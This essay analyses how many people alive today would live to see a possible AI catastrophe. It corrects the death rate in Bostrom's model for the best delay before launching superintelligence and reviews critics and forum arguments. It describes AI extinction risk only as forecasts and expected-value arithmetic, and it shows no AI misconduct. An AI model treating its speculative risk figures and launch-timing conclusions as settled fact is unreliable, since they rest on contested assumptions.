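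The gap between human-level AI and catastrophe could be very long. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters then put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two thirds of their risk fell in the twenty-second century. If that later risk is spread evenly over the century, an average of about 1% of people alive today would still be alive when the catastrophe struck, and preventing it would save almost none of them. Domain experts gave 6% and 7%, which puts most of their risk before 2100.

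A catastrophe might also come earlier than the average forecast date for AGI. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because policy and society have less time to adapt. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2031 or 2056, and the probability that it kills everyone at once is 10% if it comes early and 2% if it comes late. On average, 83% of people alive today would still be alive when AGI arrives. But if a catastrophe happens, there is a five-in-six chance that it happens in 2031, so an average of 92% would still be alive when it strikes.

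In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it falls before 2039 and a 25% chance that it falls after 2065. Treating these AGI dates as catastrophe dates gives an average surviving share of 70%, close to the 67% from the panel's catastrophe forecasts. The similarity is mostly luck, because both sets of forecasts have a median of 2050.

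The estimated dates for less severe harms are even earlier. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the panel's median date is 2035, if such an event happens.

### How published calculations treat the date

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even for a government that cares only about its present citizens. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine published risk estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over a century. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade.

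When they estimate an American's own risk of dying in such a catastrophe, they allow for the 6.45% of today's Americans who will die of other causes within the decade. They don't make this deduction when they count lives saved:

0.1 percentage points × 5/9 × 330 million = at least 181,500 American lives

The fraction 5/9 is the minimum share of people killed, given a world population below 9 billion. For a catastrophe at the end of the decade, the number of present Americans saved should be about 170,000, so the unadjusted figure is 7% too high. If the risk is spread evenly through the decade, the unadjusted figure is about 3% too high. It works better as a count of everyone living in the United States when the catastrophe happens, since immigrants and newborns replace the people who die before then.

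In their monetary valuation, Shulman and Thornley estimate that 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025. Counting only those life-years reduces the value of the programme from $646 billion to $517 billion, still above its cost of $400 billion. The corresponding share for the world in 2036 is about 76%, at 2026 death rates.

The assumed date affects the result much more through discounting. The $646 billion estimate is deliberately conservative in assuming that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, and discounting at 7% a year then halves its value. Spreading the benefit evenly over the decade would raise the estimate to about $920 billion. Correcting for deaths in the meantime would remove only about 3% of that.

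The error is much larger in estimates that multiply a whole century's risk by today's population. Suppose a billion-dollar project lowers the risk over the next hundred years by one in ten thousand. Without adjusting for deaths before the catastrophe, the project seems to save the life of someone alive today for $1,200. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the true cost is $2,700. Lewis largely avoids this problem by pricing one year's risk at a time.

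The share of today's population still alive when the catastrophe strikes has little effect on calculations that include future generations. Thorstad examines a biosecurity estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that assumes a constant 10 billion people for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. The 372 billion life-years of today's population are about 0.004% of that total.

Thorstad's main objection to such estimates is that they ignore background risk, the risk that another catastrophe would end the same future. If the total risk is 20% per century, including background risk raises the cost of a life-year in one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000. Background risk matters far less when counting only people alive today, because they have only a few decades left to live. At the same level of total risk, about 9% of the people saved from a catastrophe in 2031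 would die in a later one.

### Disagreement about the probability is much larger

The assumed date can change an estimate by a factor of about two. On average, about 99% of people alive today would still be alive if the catastrophe came next year, and 45% if the risk were spread over a century. Estimates of the catastrophe's probability differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of AI "doom" ranging from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). These figures differ by a factor of about 10,000, although some of the people listed mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of control.

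Many probabilities also come without a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question set no deadline, so the answers cannot be used to calculate an average surviving share.

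Using the superforecasters' 2022 extinction forecasts, a project that removes a hundredth of the risk before 2100 would save about 150,000 people alive today. Using the AI experts' forecasts, it would save about 1.5 million. The experts' higher probability of extinction raises the estimate by a factor of 7.9, while their earlier dates raise it by a factor of only 1.26.

The two differences compound because the experts think a catastrophe more likely and also expect it sooner. Someone who trusts both groups equally should weight each group's surviving share by the probability that group gives to a catastrophe. Most of the combined probability comes from the experts, so the weighted average of the two shares, 48% and 60%, is 59%, compared with 54% for a simple average.

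The catastrophe would have to move from 2031 to about 2100 for its date alone to change an estimate as much as the two groups' disagreement about probability does.

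## What does delay cost or save people alive today?

Whether delay helps or harms people alive today depends on what it postpones. If a catastrophe is bound to happen, postponing it gives everyone more time. If the delay holds back a risky technology that might also end ageing, many people could die waiting and miss that chance. How long to wait for such a technology depends heavily on how fast people are dying. In one central example, the best wait in a well-known model is eight months, but it rises to about nine years with real death rates.

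### Postponing a catastrophe that will happen anyway

If a policy delayed an otherwise unavoidable catastrophe from 2041 to 2056, the catastrophe would kill 5.81 billion of the people alive today instead of 7.22 billion, at 2026 death rates. The other 1.41 billion would die between the two dates from ordinary causes such as heart attacks, cancers and accidents, so the difference between the two tolls is not a count of lives saved.

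Delaying a catastrophe from 2041 to 2056 would give people alive today more time and take nothing from any of them. They would have 255 billion life-years left in 2041 and 157 billion in 2056, so in between they would live 98 billion life-years that the earlier catastrophe would have taken. That averages 13.6 of the 15 years for each of them still alive in 2041. Each further year of delay adds about one life-year for each of them still alive at the time, which is 8.0 billion life-years around 2031 and 5.8 billion around 2056.

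### Bostrom's timing model

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might kill everyone, but it might also cure ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who waits for a safer operation may die of the condition first. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks how long to wait if only people who already exist count.

It starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone at a healthy 20-year-old's death rate, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

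(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Using the life table's 44.8 years instead of 40 only lowers the limit from 97.1% to 96.8%. Who gets the treatment matters much more. One commenter on the paper pointed out that everyone in the model gets the longer life. If only 1% of people got it and the rest lived as long as they would have anyway, the limit would be 23%.

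The choice is rarely now or never, so the next version of the model lets the launch wait while researchers make it safer. It has three ingredients:

- Before launch, people die at a constant rate, m0, of 1/40 or 2.5% a year.
- After a successful launch, they die at a rate, m1, of 1/1,400 or about 0.07% a year.
- The chance that a launch at time t kills everyone is P(t) = p0 × e^(−rt). It starts at p0 and shrinks by the same fraction each year. If it shrinks by 10% a year, r is 0.105.

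The expected remaining years of life, for a launch at time t, are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share still alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years they then get. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the expression is 1.07 and the best delay is 0.67 years, or eight months.

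Bostrom runs the formula for starting risks from 1% to 99% and for rates of safety progress from 0% to 99% a year. Launching as soon as possible nearly always comes out best when the starting risk is low. Long waits are unnecessary if progress is very fast and barely reduce the risk if it is very slow, so they are best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. Otherwise the best delay is usually less than ten years.

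He then discounts future years at 3% a year, which lengthens the best delay in the 20% example from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to zero. If, in addition, people value each extra year less the more years they already have, the best delay is 1.1 years.

A later version of the model separates the wait before AGI exists from the wait between AGI and full deployment. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

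### The death rate is too high

The model gives everyone a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which is roughly the rate for the world's 70-year-olds. For a population of 8.3 billion, that means about 570,000 deaths a day. The paper's own figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the population.

If people die at a constant rate, their average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so an average of 40 years implies a rate of 1/40 per year. But the same average can come from very different patterns of death. Real people mostly die late in life, whereas under a constant rate many die soon and a few live on almost indefinitely, with 8% of today's population still alive in 2126. After 5, 15 and 30 years, the constant rate leaves 88%, 69% and 47% of people alive, compared with 96%, 87% and 70% in the life table.

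Using the correct average doesn't solve the problem, because a constant rate of 1/44.8 still puts deaths at 2.2% a year, three times the real figure. It lengthens the delay in the example from 8 months to only 19.

This error is harmless when the choice is between now and never, because that choice depends only on the average, but it is serious when the choice is between this year and next, because that depends on how many people die this year.

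### The best delay with real death rates

The model doesn't need a constant rate. Let μ(t) be the mortality hazard of today's population t years from now, which the life table puts at about 0.75% at first, 1.0% after ten years and 1.8% after thirty. Suppose that everything is ready for a launch, and consider waiting one more year. For each person still alive:

- the chance of catastrophe falls by about r × P, which is worth r × P / m1 years of life;
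- the person lives one more ordinary year, which is worth 1;
- there is a chance μ of dying before the launch, which costs μ × (1 − P) / m1 years.

At the best launch date the gains equal the loss. Multiplying through by m1 and rearranging gives

P(t) × (r + μ(t)) = μ(t) − m1

Waiting longer saves more people than die during the wait only until that date, because afterward the risk is too low for added safety to make up for the deaths. With μ fixed at 2.5%, the condition reduces to Bostrom's formula.

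If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the condition holds after 9.0 years, when the risk is 7.8%. With the constant rate, the launch goes ahead at a risk of 18.6%.

The answers differ so much because they depend on how many people die during the wait. If the launch happens today, an expected 80% of 8.30 billion people, or 6.64 billion, live to enjoy the result. If it happens in nine years, about 600 million people die first, but the risk falls enough that the expected number rises to 7.1 billion. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, 1.7 billion people would die during the same wait, and the expected number would fall to 6.1 billion.

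The next table repeats the comparison for other inputs. In each cell, the delay before the arrow uses the constant rate, as in Bostrom's paper, and the delay after it uses the 2026 life table. The life-table figures are recalculations that do not appear in the paper.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none → none | none → none | none → 9 years | 14 → 28 years |
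| 10% | none → none | 8 months → 9 years | 9 → 16 years | 14 → 19 years |
| 50% | 7 months → 2.3 years | 2.6 → 4.2 years | 3.9 → 5.5 years | 4.6 → 6.1 years |
| 90% | 8 months → 1.2 years | 1.3 → 1.8 years | 1.7 → 2.2 years | 1.9 → 2.4 years |

The correction never shortens the delay. It adds only about half a year when safety progress is very fast, and roughly 5 to 14 years when progress is slow and the risk is high enough to justify waiting. The 20% example is one of the most sensitive cases because, with the constant rate, it is just above the threshold for launching immediately.

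The choice of death rate also changes the risk below which an immediate launch is better than waiting. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that threshold is 18.6% with the constant rate but only about 6% with the real death rate. The same applies to a pause after AGI exists. If the rapid early progress is over and the risk now falls by just 5% a year, it is better to end the pause once the risk is below 32% with the constant rate, but only once it is below about 12% with today's real death rate.

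The best delay is nine years, but launching at any time between 5 and 15 years from now gives people alive today a life expectancy within about 2% of the best possible. Launching immediately or waiting about 21 years gives them a life expectancy 7% below the best. If death rates fall by 1% a year during the wait, the best delay rises to nearly ten years.

Even if people lived forever after a successful launch, instead of 1,400 years, the best delay in the example would be 8.4 years with real death rates and about five months with the constant rate. A longer life raises what people lose by dying while they wait, but it raises what they lose in a failed launch by the same proportion. Some commenters thought the 1,400 years were arbitrary and drove the result. One wrote, incorrectly, that a million or a billion years would make the model's answer "launch immediately" for all but extreme inputs.

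### Discounting and a better life after launch

With a discount rate ρ, the condition for the best date becomes

P(t) × (r + μ(t) + ρ) = μ(t) − m1

At 3% a year, the best delay in the example is 10.7 years with real death rates and 2.6 years with Bostrom's, so the gap between the two delays is about as large as before.

The gap closes if people discount the future and expect a much better life after the launch. With 3% discounting and a life twice as good, the best delay is 2.3 years with real death rates and zero with a constant rate. If life after the launch were ten times as good, launching at once would be best with either at a risk of 20%. Without discounting, doubling the quality of life hardly changes the nine years.

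This is because discounting shrinks 1,400 years of life to the equivalent of about 33, which makes missing nine years of a much better life a large loss rather than a trivial one. In that version of the model, the main loss from delay is that living people wait longer for their lives to improve, so counting the deaths correctly makes less difference. How much better life would become is also far harder to estimate than a death rate.

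### Who loses by waiting

The average hides a conflict between generations. Bostrom stresses that the old and the sick lose most from delay because they are the least likely to live to see the launch. The condition for the best date can be solved for one person at a time, using that person's own risk of dying. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, it gives roughly:

| Age now | Chance of dying this year | Best delay for that person |
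|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.16% | 18 years |
| 45 | 0.3% | 11 years |
| 60 | 1.0% | 5 years |
| 70 | 2.4% | 6 months |
| 80 | 5.9% | none |

Most of the world's people are under 45 and would do best to wait longer than 11 years. The best date for the population as a whole is earlier because the people who die in the next decade are mostly old, and in this model each of them loses a chance at 1,400 years of life. The model counts an 80-year-old's death as the same loss as a child's, whereas an ordinary count of life-years would treat the child's death as a much larger loss.

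Bostrom considers several ways of weighting these interests. Giving priority to the worst off tends to favour an earlier launch, since people who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. He rejects the view that a life is complete at around 70 and that further years add little, which would favour a much later launch. He argues that old age seems dispensable mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

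He adds that old people may accept some delay for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may accept an earlier date for their parents' sake. He expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries, although younger, can expect to die sooner on average than people in rich ones, and therefore have more reason to hurry. This isn't true of every pair of countries over every period. For example, a larger share of people in Nigeria than in Japan would still be alive for a launch in 30 years.

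### An argument from a wrong table

Similar reasoning came up in a 2025 online discussion about slowing AI down. One participant argued that if AGI took more than 50 years to build, most people alive today would die of ageing first, so someone who cared only about those people should rush if doing so carried less than a 50% chance of extinction. The participant does care about future generations and thinks superintelligence would more likely than not kill everyone.

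To support this, the participant posted a table made by ChatGPT of how many of today's people would be dead after each decade. The right-hand columns add the life table and Bostrom's constant rate:

| Years from now | ChatGPT's table | 2026 life table | Constant 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| 20 | 25% | 18% | 39% |
| 30 | 49% | 30% | 53% |
| 40 | 74% | 43% | 63% |
| 50 | 86% | 57% | 71% |

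ChatGPT's table is accurate for the first decade but badly wrong after that. It shows about 4.1 billion people dying between years 20 and 40, or 205 million a year. In the life table, deaths among people alive today never exceed about 114 million a year.

If waiting made the launch perfectly safe, the highest extinction risk worth taking to avoid the wait would equal the share of people who would die during it. For a 30-year wait, that share is 49% in ChatGPT's table but 30% in the life table. By the life table, a 50% risk is worth taking only if the wait would be about 45 years or longer. The original claim about 50 years therefore still holds, but narrowly, since 57% would die in that time. For waits of 20 to 40 years, ChatGPT's table considerably overstates the case for rushing.

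The participant also described a rule that such a person might follow, which is to slow down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The condition for the best launch date gives the exact break-even:

yearly fall in risk = μ × (1 − P) − m1

At a current risk of 20% and today's death rate, the threshold is about half a percentage point. It would rise to 0.7 points in ten years and 1.4 in thirty, as today's population ages. A threshold of one point is therefore too strict now but would be too lenient in the 2050s. With a constant death rate of 2.5%, the threshold would be 1.9 points from the start.

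A delay has to reduce the risk by less when the risk starts higher, because the people who die waiting had less chance of a long life anyway. During a ten-year delay, 8% of people alive today would die. To make up for those deaths, the delay has to cut a 20% risk by about 7 percentage points, but a 50% risk by only 4.5 points.

The participant worried that anyone who followed the one-point rule consistently would probably wipe out humanity within a century, since a 1% risk taken every year compounds to 63% over 100 years. Another participant replied that the risk wouldn't be taken every year, because after the transition to superintelligence there would be few further chances to trade human control of the future for longer lives.

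The same reply argued for substantial delay even when only people alive today count. It suggested spending around ten years with closely controlled AI systems no more capable than top human experts before building anything far beyond them. Those systems could do safety research and perhaps also reduce deaths in the meantime. This view would not support the much longer pauses that some campaigners want. But the reply put the chance that society would do even as much as it recommends at only about 7%, so in practice someone who held this view would still be asking for more caution than there is.

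The recalculated delays support that reply. Ten years is close to the best delay if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and shorter than the best delay if the risk starts at 50%. It would be too long if safety progress were very fast or the starting risk were only a few percent.

### Objections to the framework

Correcting the death rate doesn't resolve the larger disagreement about the model, because most critics object to what it counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom agrees that an aligned superintelligence would offer excellent prospects for much longer lives, but objects that the paper presenting the model considers only people alive today, and mostly how well and how long they live rather than what they want. Haggstrom suggests that few ordinary people would say they'd accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

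Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the comments on the paper. People alive today want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A theory that counts only existing people could still give weight to those wishes, but the model leaves them out.

Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view as a whole. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also sensibly advises readers not to fixate on his paper's numbers, and most of the qualitative pattern survives the correction. Fast safety progress still leads to short waits, and the longest waits still require a high risk. But the conclusion that moderate risk and moderate progress justify only a few months' delay came from the death rate.

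Even a small concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One commenter reran the original model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. The best delay in the 20% example went from eight months to 11 years, and those people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. With real death rates, the same sacrifice allows a delay of about 24 years.

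The commenter also raised the concern that rerunning the model each year for everyone alive then might give the same wait, say three years, every time, so the launch would never come. The wait wouldn't stay the same, because the risk falls in the meantime and less waiting remains. But new births keep the population younger and its death rate lower, so repeated recalculation would push the launch in the example back from nine years to nearly ten. Bostrom does worry that the launch could be postponed endlessly, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

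The same commenter pointed out that one of the paper's footnotes lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of people killed. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that he meant the 97% only as the point up to which life expectancy rises, not as an acceptable risk. He also saw a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing a technology to go ahead.

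Haggstrom also objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk, and the paper does not discuss consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population seems to Haggstrom like a reasonable minimum. In the surgery comparison, the patient normally decides, whereas with AI a few companies or governments would decide for everybody, including the 30-year-olds who would do better to wait 18 years.

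On the other hand, the model may understate the harm of waiting, because it assumes a delay goes as planned. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. Computing hardware could also keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and more dangerous. Each of these would make the risk fall more slowly than expected, or even rise. If a pause brought no safety progress at all, r would be zero, and 62 million people would die in its first year while the launch became no safer for the survivors.
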